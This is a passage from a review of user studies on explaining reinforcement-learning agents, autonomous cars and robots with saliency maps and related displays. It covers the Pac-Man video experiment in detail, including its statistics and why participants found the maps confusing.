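Later experiments have measured effort for other explanations of agents, but none compared load ratings for the same game with and without a saliency map. The closest is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, in which Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested SARFA maps of Ms. Pac-Man agents. They trained each agent for one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of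 explanation.

Participants rated how easy it was to identify the goal on a scale from 1 to 5. The SARFA maps averaged 2.72, compared with 3.23 for videos of the agent's decisions in a similar situation. People found the maps fairly hard to use, but a display of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps scored lowest, at 2.61. Every question came with an explanation, so the ratings don't measure how much difficulty the maps added to the task.

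With SARFA maps, participants identified the goal correctly 22.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Using a hidden timer, Towers and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between correct and incorrect answers (p = 0.63), so spending longer on a map apparently didn't help people interpret it. Missing information may have been a bigger problem than mental effort, since a map of one decision shows little about the reward an agent is pursuing over a whole game.

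As in Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions were a poor guide to their understanding. Participants said they were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers they gave with SARFA maps, but only about 24 per cent of those 188 were correct. A person who misreads a map without realising it may report little effort.

Extra pictures do not always increase mental effort. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of an agent trying to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a simple two-dimensional world. The agent chose its actions based on images. In each of four scenarios, it struggled because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to work out what had changed.

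Everyone saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the scene should have looked for the agent to take the right action. These participants identified the cause 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others. They also reported a significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX (p ≈ 0.0001), but both groups took about the same time per scenario (3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without).

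Unlike saliency maps, these pictures show what the agent would have needed, so a viewer can compare two images and see that an object is missing. A saliency map might highlight the place where the object used to be, or nothing at all, and the viewer would still have to work out the reason. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that mental load depends partly on how much an explanation leaves people to infer, not just on how much it shows them. To test this for saliency maps, researchers would have to add a group that saw saliency maps of the same failures.

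Explanations also reduced mental demand and effort in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of people working with an optimisation program rather than a game-playing agent. The format of the explanation, such as a visual display or written rules, made no significant difference to the overall load.

People who have to act while they read an explanation may have less attention to spare. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which a person and an agent make soup together in a small kitchen. The agent announced its next action, such as putting an onion in a pot. In a pilot with eight graduate students, continuous announcements were overwhelming, partly because the agent kept changing its plan. The researchers then limited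 announcements to moments when they might help the two players coordinate, with at least six seconds between them.

In the main experiment, 38 people played four 80-second rounds with written announcements, spoken ones or none, and completed the NASA-TLX after each round. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant differences in workload. Mental demand averaged 3.12 out of 7 with text and 3.15 with speech. But with 14 people in the text group and 10 in the speech group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between them, so a smaller one remains possible.

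Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds. One said they had been looking at the middle of the screen, while the messages appeared at the bottom. This is another weakness of load ratings, which can be low because people didn't read the explanation. A saliency overlay would be harder to miss because it sits on top of the game, but it would also get in the way of the objects the player needs to see.

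## The Pac-Man video experiment and what its participants found confusing

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) put such an overlay on videos of agents playing Pac-Man and tested it on people online. They separately varied whether the videos had green highlighting and how they chose the moments of play. Carefully chosen moments clearly helped participants understand the agents. The highlighting brought no significant gain, and the participants' comments give some clues as to why.

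### Three agents and two kinds of clip

The researchers trained three DQN agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man for 5 million steps each. In this game, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points and a power pill 50. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points or more apiece. The agents differed only in their rewards:

- The regular agent learned from the game score.
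- The power-pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent learned from the game score but received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The researchers therefore knew what they had trained each agent to pursue and could mark participants' answers against it.

They recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and cut five short clips from each recording. Half of the participants saw random clips, in which common situations turned up most often. The other half saw a strategy summary made by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for moments when the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimates. It measures the importance of a situation s as the gap between the two highest Q-values:

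I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

In a made-up example where the best two actions are worth 8.0 and 7.9, the moment's importance is only 0.1. If they are worth 8.0 and 5.0, the importance is 3.0, and the moment is a good candidate for a clip. The program picks the most important moments and skips any that look too similar to one it has already picked.

An earlier version of the program used the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. That worked poorly here because the Atari game has nine actions and two of the three agents clearly avoided some of them, so their lowest Q-values could be arbitrary. The new measure can miss important moments because "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. At a junction where turning left is vital, the top two Q-values may be almost equal, and the program may skip that moment.

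Half of the people in each of these groups also saw saliency maps, which made four groups of 33 or 34. Huber and colleagues made the maps with their selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which highlights only a small area, and added them to the green channel of the picture. The published article gives the total as 133 people, but their 2020 draft gives 134, which matches the 402 answers that both versions report for each written question, at three answers per person.

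The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Most had last played Pac-Man more than five years earlier. They read the rules, played the game and had to pass a quiz. The groups that saw the green patches of highlighting also had to read about saliency maps and pass a quiz on them.

### Describing the agents and choosing the better player

In the first task, participants watched the clips of one agent at a time. They described its strategy in their own words and chose the objects they thought mattered most to it, up to three from a list of six that included Pac-Man, power pills and ghosts. The researchers had fixed the scoring beforehand. For example, choosing the power pills or Pac-Man for the power-pill agent earned a point, and choosing anything else lost one.

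In the second task, participants saw the clips of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score, and each correct choice earned a bonus of 10 cents. The researchers had hidden the score by blacking out the lower part of the screen. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

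| Clips | Green highlighting | Chose the better player | Object score | Satisfaction in the first task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Without highlighting, people who saw selected clips did significantly better than people who saw random ones at choosing the better player (p = 0.014) and picking the important objects (p = 0.008). With highlighting, people who saw selected clips were again much better at picking the important objects (p = 0.00003), but not significantly better at choosing the better player (p = 0.18). People were also more satisfied with the selected clips in the first task.

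None of the comparisons between people who saw saliency maps and people who did not was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, because each group had only about 30 people after the researchers removed those who had not properly watched the videos. Judging by the published confidence intervals, adding maps to selected clips could change how often participants chose the better player by anywhere from about −13 to +15 percentage points.

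### Two possible benefits and a possible cost

Huber and colleagues point to two results that came close to significance. Among people who saw random clips, those with highlighting chose the better player 65 per cent of the time, and those without it 54 per cent (p = 0.062). Among people who saw selected clips, those with highlighting wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies, with an average score of 2.13 against 1.50 for those without it (p = 0.088).

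Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers ran nine tests of the highlighting. If the highlighting had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be more than a 20% chance of two or more p-values below 0.1.

People who saw the maps gave better descriptions mainly because they more often wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which earned a point for each of the three agents. One participant wrote that the agent seemed to watch "the area directly in front of it". This is a fair reading of the maps, and people without maps seldom mentioned it. But the researchers do not report hiding or otherwise changing the area around Pac-Man to confirm that the agents relied on it. The scores are therefore evidence that people could see where the maps were green, but not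 that they understood the agent.

The table also shows that with random clips, people who saw the highlighting had an average object score of 0.73, about half that of people who did not. The paper tested only whether highlighting raised the score, which gave a p-value of 0.965. A test for a lower score would have given about 0.035, so this possible harm is at least as well supported as either possible benefit. One explanation is that in an uneventful clip the green fell on whatever was near Pac-Man, such as ordinary pellets, and participants took those to be the agent's goal.

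The agents' different goals made this a hard test for saliency maps. All three agents seemed to respond mostly to Pac-Man's surroundings, so their maps may have looked much alike. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that saliency maps might do better with agents that differ in something other than their goals. The selected clips, by contrast, often showed the agent going after its goal, and one participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!"

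When participants who saw the highlighting explained their answers, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green areas in the first task, and even fewer did in the second. They mostly described how the agent had played. Some may have used the maps without saying so, as in the strategy-game experiment. Others had clearly decided against them. One wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much", and another did not believe that the highlighting was "useful or relevant".

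### Too fast to follow, and too small to see

The researchers did not count how many people had each kind of difficulty. They list plausible causes of the confusion, based on a few comments from the main experiment, feedback from pilot studies, a test of the network, and their own reasoning about these. The evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) helps sort such causes of confusion by distinguishing an explanation's legibility (whether people can make out its parts), readability (whether they can take in what the parts mean) and interpretability (whether they can use it to reason about the system). A new colour or a slower video might make a map more legible or readable, but it cannot add information that the map lacks.

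Huber and colleagues suggest that people have trouble following a map that keeps moving. Their agents chose a new action every four frames and the videos ran at 30 frames a second, so viewers saw 7.5 decisions a second, each with its own map. A clip covered the chosen moment and about ten decisions on either side, or just under three seconds. Viewers had very little time to compare the green patches with the ghosts, the pellets and Pac-Man's next turn.

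Speed may have been the main obstacle, but this remains a conjecture. Participants could pause the videos whenever they liked, and this was not enough. Those who saw highlighting did not pause noticeably more often than the others or spend noticeably longer on the tasks, perhaps because they did not think the maps were worth stopping for. A direct test would compare the same maps as video and as still frames.

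Saliency maps on still images have not done well either. Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people 16 photographs each, with heatmaps of an image classifier's decisions, and asked whether the classifier had been right. On average, people answered correctly 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but their confidence averaged 73 per cent. They seem to have answered "right" about two-thirds of the time whether or not the classifier had made a mistake. The images did not move, so the speed of a video cannot explain this result, though the task may have been too hard for any heatmap to help.

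One of the Pac-Man participants complained about size: "it needed to be bigger or more prominent to be of more use". This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that the map was hard to read. The green areas were small partly by design. The researchers chose their selective method to give viewers less to take in, so a more noticeable map may be harder to use.

Making the highlighting larger can also change what people conclude from it. Zhao, Li and Berger studied this in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023), using 90 people and photographs of familiar objects. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same saliency map, drawn with different settings, and selected those that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that marked each area as important or not.

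The maps were deliberately imperfect, and people were more forgiving of maps that marked too much than of maps that marked too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, compared with 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. If viewers of Pac-Man react the same way, a bigger green patch might look more convincing without reflecting the agent any more accurately.

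The style of drawing also mattered. As the overlap between map and object improved, people's acceptance of masks rose only about half as fast as their acceptance of heatmaps and contours. Zhao and colleagues think that people used the shades to dismiss fainter areas, which a mask does not allow. Participants also rated contours as somewhat more mentally demanding than heatmaps (5.6 compared with 4.97), but the margins of error overlap. The green overlay in the Pac-Man videos had shades too, so its design was reasonable in this respect. However, the study used photographs, so it does not show whether people can use the shades while the picture is moving.

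### Flicker, and the cost of removing it

Participants in the pilot studies complained that the videos flickered too much. One reason was that the old console does not draw every object in every frame, so ghosts and pellets appeared to blink. The researchers combined each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. This reduced the blinking considerably but sometimes left red pellets showing through blue ghosts.

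The maps would have flickered too if each had abruptly replaced the last, so the researchers blended them, making the green move gradually from one decision's map to the next. Only every fourth frame showed the exact map of a decision, and the three frames in between showed mixtures. A viewer who paused the video would usually have landed on a mixture.

They also adjusted the brightness so that the strongest point in each decision's map always had the same value. This keeps the highlighting visible, but viewers cannot compare one moment with another, because a patch may look just as bright when it contributes little to the agent's estimate as when it contributes a lot. Viewers could therefore misread a map that is right about the agent. No participant complained of this in the published comments, but they would have had no way to notice it.

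Another way to adjust a saliency map is to change its colours. Labarta and colleagues tested three colour schemes, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were about as accurate as everyone else under all three schemes, but they were less confident and found the task more effortful. The gap in confidence was wider with Cividis than with an ordinary blue, white and red scheme.

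The study gives only indirect evidence about how colour affects accuracy, because its published tests compare people with and without impairments under each colour scheme, not the schemes with one another. Accuracy was also so close to guessing that a better colour could have revealed little. The Pac-Man experiment excluded people who said they were colour-blind, so its results do not apply to them.

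Müller's review also gives little reason to expect that changing the maps' appearance would help much. The studies it covers used heatmaps, outlines, blurred areas, boxes and clouds of pixels. Müller found that the method behind a map and its appearance had "surprisingly little impact" on people's performance compared with the task they were given. The review left out videos, where appearance may matter more.

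### Learning what the green areas mean

Another Pac-Man participant felt the highlighting came with "somewhat of a learning curve". Huber and colleagues had noticed this in their pilot studies too, where people who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. The short explanation and quiz had apparently not been enough for people without that knowledge.

Of the 19 people in the main experiment who had taken an AI course or done AI research, 17 properly watched the videos in the second task. Among those who saw selected clips, the four with highlighting made ten correct choices out of twelve, and the five without it made eight out of fifteen. This fits the idea that experts get more from the maps, but a couple of different answers would have removed much of the gap. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it.

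The photograph study suggests otherwise. More than half of its 455 participants rated their experience with explanations of AI as intermediate or advanced, yet the group did little better than guessing. People on a paid survey site may overstate their experience, and those who know about such explanations in general may not have practised with heatmaps. A better experiment would train some people on agents whose behaviour the researchers have already confirmed, give them feedback, and then test everyone on new agents.

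The clearest example of a misreading also comes from the pilot studies, where some people thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, because they assumed it was taking more into account. According to Huber and colleagues, its attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important. A participant in the main experiment was unsure whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around more or one that "focused more in a small area".

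This mistake is understandable, because a human player who watches the whole maze is probably a careful one, and words such as "attention" and "looking" make it easy to compare the agent to a human. The researchers' interpretation has some support from Greydanus and colleagues, whose Breakout agents had diffuse maps early in training and more concentrated ones later.

A narrow map is no more reliable a sign of a good agent than a wide one. The width of the highlighting depends partly on the method, as the difference between standard and selective relevance propagation shows, and an agent can concentrate on the wrong thing. Viewers cannot judge an agent's skill from the width of its map unless they know how the method behaves on agents of known quality.

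People do not always favour spread-out maps. In the photograph study by Zhao and colleagues, participants were less likely to accept a map when its highlighting was scattered, though they tolerated maps that covered too much. They could compare the map with an object, and scattered patches plainly did not match it. The Pac-Man viewers had no such reference, so they had to rely on their own idea of what good attention looks like.

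Nobody has measured how common the misreading is, and the main experiment could not, because all three agents had the same amount of training. Researchers could use one method to make maps of the same agent early and late in training, then show people the maps and ask which version plays better.

A caption could correct this particular mistake by explaining that widespread highlighting does not mean careful play, or that green marks what contributed to the agent's estimate of future reward. This would help viewers read the map, but they would still have to work out what the agent was doing with the highlighted area.

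### How a highlighted area affects later moves

To interpret a saliency map of a photograph, a viewer mostly has to recognise which objects contributed to the label. Huber and colleagues argue that with a map for an agent, the viewer also has to infer how the highlighted area affects a long series of actions. A corridor highlighted in green, for example, may lead to a power pill that the agent is heading for or to a ghost that it is avoiding.

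This is the researchers' argument, and no participant put it in those words, but the results are consistent with it. The maps made people more likely to say where the agent was looking, while the selected clips made them more likely to name its goal. A later experiment by Towers and colleagues gives stronger support, because participants shown SARFA maps did no better than chance at identifying agents' goals.

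Slowing down the video or enlarging the green area would not solve this problem. A caption could say that the agent is going for the power pill, but someone would have to establish that by other means, and most of the explanation would then come from the caption rather than the saliency map.

### Which question does the map answer?

The last difficulty the researchers list is that their maps barely differed from one action to another, as their test with scrambled networks had indicated. They measured this on the network but did not test how it affected participants. They suspect it made the maps less useful, since earlier work had found that people prefer explanations specific to a decision.

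*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most saliency maps do not make clear which question they answer. A person may want to know why a program labelled a photograph "husky", or why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", another breed. Fur texture might explain the choice between the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the program chose "dog" over "cat". A viewer who sees highlighted fur without knowing the question can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

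The questions differ in two ways. A question can concern a single answer or compare that answer with an alternative, and it can concern a narrow category, such as huskies, or a broad one, such as dogs. The same distinctions apply to Pac-Man.

| Type of question | About a photograph | About Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow answer | Why "husky"? | Why did the agent go left? |
| One narrow answer against another | Why "husky" and not "shih-tzu"? | Why left and not right? |
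| One narrow answer against the rest of its group | Why "husky" and not another dog? | Why left and not any other direction? |
| One broad answer | Why "dog"? | Why did it run away? |
| One broad answer against another | Why "car" and not "truck"? | Why run away and not collect pellets? |

The researchers meant the green highlighting to answer the first question. But the maps for different actions were so similar that they mostly showed something vaguer, which was what the agent was responding to on the screen.

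Researchers can design a map for a comparison, and Elisha and colleagues propose a variant of the deletion test to check whether it works. For the question "why left and not right?", the test would black out the brightest 10 per cent of the map's pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. At each step, it would record

p(right) − p(left)

where p is the probability that the agent gives to each action. Suppose that the probabilities start at 0.7 for left and 0.2 for right, a difference of −0.5. If blacking out the brightest tenth changes them to 0.4 and 0.5, the difference becomes 0.1, and the map has found something that tipped the choice towards left. The final score is the area under the curve of these differences.

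Elisha and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no human participants. Their claim that people misread maps because the question is unclear is therefore a reasonable argument that their tests did not check. The test also relies on blacked-out pictures. They report that blur and noise gave similar trends for photographs, unlike in the Atari benchmark.

The chess experiment by Puri and colleagues is the best sign that the question matters to people, since only the maps specific to the right move helped players find that move.

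The Pac-Man participants had to say what strategy an agent followed and which of two agents played better. Neither question is in the table, which covers only single decisions. Even an ideal map of why Pac-Man turned left would have given them only one small piece of evidence about either question.

### Maps on request

Huber and colleagues propose starting with selected clips and showing a map only when the viewer asks what the agent is paying attention to. This would leave the game visible the rest of the time and give people less to take in at once. Viewers might also be able to look at a still map of a moment they care about, which would address the problem of speed more directly than a pause button does. The researchers also suggest adding written explanations of the map, perhaps delivered by an animated character. Members of the team later tried showing reward bars alongside the clips.

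A small study of clips without saliency maps suggests that letting people choose what to watch has drawbacks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), eight people could request clips of an agent by describing the events they wanted to see, while five others watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Both groups had to work out what triggered a change in the agent's behaviour. After two videos, four of the five people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips had guessed the right trigger, compared with two of the eight who requested clips.

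The people who made requests felt more in control and were more satisfied. They could also test a guess by asking for clips of the suspected trigger and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed. With 13 people, the difference in first guesses may be due to chance, but it suggests that when maps are shown on request, newcomers may not know which moments to ask about. A program would probably still have to suggest some.

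## Highlighted camera images in driving and robotics

A passenger in a self-driving car may see coloured shapes over the road that look much like the green patches in the Pac-Man videos. But most of these displays show something different, so the results from games may not apply to them.

The usual display shows what the car has detected. A program assigns every pixel of the camera image to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or sign, which is called semantic segmentation, and the display gives each class a colour. A saliency map instead marks the parts of the image that influenced the car's decision.

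Suppose a car brakes for a cyclist while a pedestrian waits on the far pavement. A detection display would colour both people. A faithful saliency map of the braking would mark the cyclist but might leave the pedestrian dark, even if the car had detected her. A passenger who mistook the saliency map for a detection display would think the car had missed her. A passenger who made the opposite mistake would think every coloured object was affecting the brakes.

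Some overlays advise the driver rather than explain what the car did. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025), for example, proposes highlighting the areas a driver should look at before taking over from an automated car.

### Which highlighted regions changed the steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether the regions a steering network attended to affected its output. They trained the network on about 16 hours of recorded video to predict how the human drivers had steered, and it never controlled a real car.

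Like the game agents of Mott and colleagues, this network had built-in attention. It turned each camera image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and largely ignored the cells with little attention weight. But a large weight meant only that the network passed a cell's content to its later stages. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand. The network has to attend to such places in case there is a sign, and a later stage can then ignore them.

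To find out which regions affected the steering predictions, the researchers scattered 500 random points over the attention maps of several consecutive frames, with more points where the attention was stronger. A clustering program grouped the points into "blobs". The researchers then set all the pixels inside one blob to zero, ran the network again and checked whether its predictions became less accurate. If they did not, the researchers removed that blob from the map.

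In one collection of videos, 62 per cent of the highlighted blobs made no difference, and in another, 58 per cent made none. A passenger looking at the raw attention map would therefore see about three irrelevant blobs for every two that mattered, and could not tell which were which. The dark areas, which the network had largely excluded, would be more informative than the bright ones.

These percentages depend on the test. Like the tests on game agents, it can miss regions that duplicate each other, such as two lane markings, and the network may react to the blacked-out patch itself. The test also keeps a blob only if blacking it out makes the steering less accurate, so it could discard one that was pulling the steering in the wrong direction, which a passenger would particularly want to know about.

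The size of the highlighted area was also partly the designers' choice. Kim and Canny trained versions of the network with a setting that encouraged attention to spread out. As they raised it from 0 to 10 and then 20, the highlighting covered more of the road, but the average steering error on one dataset hardly changed, at 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees. If passengers took widespread attention as a sign of quality, as some Pac-Man viewers did, they could prefer a network that steered hardly any better than the others.

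Kim and Canny intended their maps for groups including passengers, insurers and the police, but they report no tests with any of them. Developers also use saliency maps to check steering networks. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares the maps of a network trained on American roads before and after it was adapted to Australian ones. Such a comparison can show that the highlighting has moved to the appropriate side of the road, but masking the highlighted areas would still be needed to show that the network uses them to steer.

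### Showing passengers what the car has detected

User experiments in driving have mostly tested displays that show which objects the car has detected. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, both run online. In the first, 32 people watched five versions of a 50-second simulated ride. One version had no overlay, and the others coloured the detected objects either on a tablet or directly on the view through the windows.

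The windscreen version that coloured road users and signs did best. Situation awareness, or how well people felt they understood what was happening around them, averaged 19.56, compared with 16.25 without an overlay. Trust was also higher (5.17 compared with 4.29), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). People found the tablet more mentally demanding than the windscreen, probably because they had to match the objects on it to the scene outside.

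The simulation coloured every object perfectly, which a real car could not do. For the second experiment, the researchers filmed a ride through a busy city centre and ran a segmentation program on the video. Each of 41 people watched the ride with and without the overlay. Situation awareness rose again with the overlay, from 16.61 to 21.02 (p = 0.002). Trust stayed almost the same (3.31 without the overlay and 3.32 with it), and mental load did not change significantly (8.05 and 8.85).

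The overlay flickered when the program's confidence in a detection was low. The researchers kept the flicker to show how well the detection worked, but some participants found it disturbing. It had the intended effect on one participant, who said, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works." This participant had trusted the car more without the overlay. An unchanged average level of trust may therefore hide increases in some people and decreases in others.

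The rise in situation awareness is less certain than it looks, because participants rated their own awareness. The first experiment asked how far away the car could detect objects, a question with a right answer, and people's estimates did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants also saw the ride both with and without colours, which may have encouraged them to rate the coloured version as more informative.

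A larger experiment avoided this problem by showing each person only one version. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people, split into eight groups, watched a filmed city ride. Depending on the group, an overlay showed detected objects, predictions of what other road users would do, the car's planned path, some combination of these, or nothing. Overall situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but showing detected objects improved ratings of understanding.

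The predictions took the most mental effort. People who saw them rated their mental workload at 12.40 out of 20, compared with 9.89 for people who did not, and complained more about clutter. Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5 and did not make the car's next action significantly clearer.

People who saw the predictions also thought that the car recognised fewer pedestrians, although the ride was the same. Colley and colleagues take their results as a sign that people trust automated cars too much when they can't see how the cars work. But people may also have rated the car lower because they disliked a cluttered display. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers drew the vehicles' paths by hand and no automated system was driving, so there was no real level of reliability to compare people's trust with.

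Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, studied how people respond as they get used to such a display. For three days, 50 people watched an eight-minute commute every morning and evening, with overlays showing detected objects and whether pedestrians were about to cross. Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people felt safer. Mental workload stayed about the same.

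Everyone in this experiment saw the overlay, so trust may have risen because participants watched six uneventful rides. Some participants asked to see the car's intended path, the feature that had lowered trust in 2022. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which showing the path raised trust, so the effect of showing it probably depends on the design or the situation.

Detection colours may also help people who control a vehicle remotely. In two user studies, *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* found that views that coloured only certain types of object were often as good as a realistic view for noticing hazards and following the scene, and sometimes better. These viewers needed to understand the road rather than why a car made a decision.

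### Comparing detection with attention

In a road experiment, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023, *What and When to Explain?*) used mixed reality to show passengers in real vehicles what the car perceived, what it attended to, or both. The displays appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding to cognitive load.

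*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a later summary of the group's work, reports that these displays built trust and awareness better than "abstract attention heatmaps". It concludes that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing rather than why.

This is good evidence that passengers would rather see recognisable objects than a heatmap, but weaker evidence about what they understand, because a display can raise trust without showing people why the car acted as it did. If a heatmap revealed that a car was attending to bushes, lower trust might be the right response. Kim and Kim also describe their road tests as "Wizard-of-Oz" tests, in which a hidden person does some of what participants believe the machine is doing. If that person was driving, the heatmap could not have shown the real reasons for the car's movements.

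Passengers may not be able to tell a sensible heatmap from a strange one. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), 20 people with varied driving experience judged whether heatmaps over driving scenes showed a real driver's gaze. They recognised 55.86 per cent of the real ones, which someone could match by answering "real" at random slightly more than half the time. The heatmaps represented gaze rather than what affected a network, but the result is a reason not to rely on passengers to spot a faulty map.

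The timing of a display may matter as much as its content. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that constant explanations add unnecessary load in familiar situations. When a car slows for a pedestrian, highlighting her could be vital if the driver has missed her but is redundant if the driver has already seen her. They propose tracking the driver's gaze to tell these cases apart, but have not yet tested this with passengers. They also cite a review of 59 studies in which developers had mostly decided what to explain, with little involvement from users.

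None of these experiments showed passengers a saliency map that had passed a test like Kim and Canny's and then asked them to predict the car's next move or notice a mistake. We therefore don't know whether people would do as poorly with such a map as they did with maps of game agents. Road scenes are more familiar than games, which might make the maps easier to interpret, but passengers have less time to study them.

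### A robot that outlines what affects its speed

In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran the robot experiment closest to the game studies. They trained a robot by reinforcement learning to avoid obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. For each direction, they calculated how strongly a small change in the measured distance would affect the robot's forward speed (the gradient). In a virtual-reality scene, they drew a white outline around each object, which was thicker where this effect was stronger.

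Each of 24 people watched 48 short scenes, some with outlines, some with the laser beams visible, and some with both or neither. The robot moved for three seconds and stopped, and the person ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. De Heuvel and colleagues compared this ranking with the one from the gradients, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

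The average was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Five objects make ten pairs, so if there are no ties, people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without. This gain is small given that the outlines displayed the same scores the researchers used as the right answers. Without outlines, people could already do fairly well by choosing objects that were close to the robot or in its way.

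The experiment measured how well people could read the outlines, not whether the outlines correctly showed what influenced the robot. The gradients also covered only forward speed, so an object that made the robot turn could have had a thin outline.

Participants' impressions again differed from their performance. They rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot at 4.6 out of 7 with no display and 5.5 with either the outlines or the laser beams, but the beams did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display significantly changed their trust ratings, and participants did not have to predict where the robot would go next.

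### Highlighting in vision-language-action models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. Researchers often publish pictures of what these models attend to, mainly to diagnose the models. In *VLA-Trace*, attention overlapped more with the robot and the object together than with the object alone. This is consistent with the large drop in success when the researchers hid the robot's body. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed.

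Some papers draw stronger conclusions from the pictures. *WorldGuide* (2026) treats low attention to walls and countertops as demonstrating "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Low attention makes this plausible, but the direct test is to change the background and see whether the robot still succeeds. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) more cautiously presents its saliency maps of camera-driven robots as consistent with its measurements.

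A map may look human because of how researchers trained the model. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses human gaze in training, and the resulting attention maps are sharper and closer to where people look. Viewers would probably find these maps more convincing, but the resemblance comes partly from the training, so it is not independent evidence that the robot uses the highlighted objects as a person would.

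In other work, the robot uses the map. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses a 16-by-16 attention map to choose which part of the camera image to crop. *ATA* (2026) uses attention as a mask that suppresses parts of the image the model treats as irrelevant. *ActGaze* (2026) changes parts of the image to find which regions matter for an action, much as Kim and Canny did, and uses the result to guide precise movements. Better performance would show that these maps help the robot, but a person watching the robot might still not understand them.

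*Premover* (2026) colours only the patches that score at least 0.8 for relevance to the instruction in its published overlays, so a viewer can't tell a patch that scored 0.79 from one that scored zero. The highlighting often extends beyond the named object to nearby handles, lids or surfaces. A developer may recognise these as places the robot could touch, while someone else may think the robot has misjudged the object's edges.

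No published experiment appears to have tested whether overlays like these help people supervise a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. A useful one would show operators the robot's camera view with and without the overlay, and measure how often they stopped the robot before it failed and how often they stopped it needlessly.

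## The argument for explaining in symbols, and how it is done

When a saliency map highlights a handle in a robot's camera image, the operator still has to work out why the handle matters. A symbolic explanation would give the reason in terms people already use for objects, relations, conditions or goals, such as "the drawer won't open because a cup is in the way". Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems need to be able to explain themselves in symbols, even if they don't use symbols to make their decisions.

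### The case for a shared vocabulary

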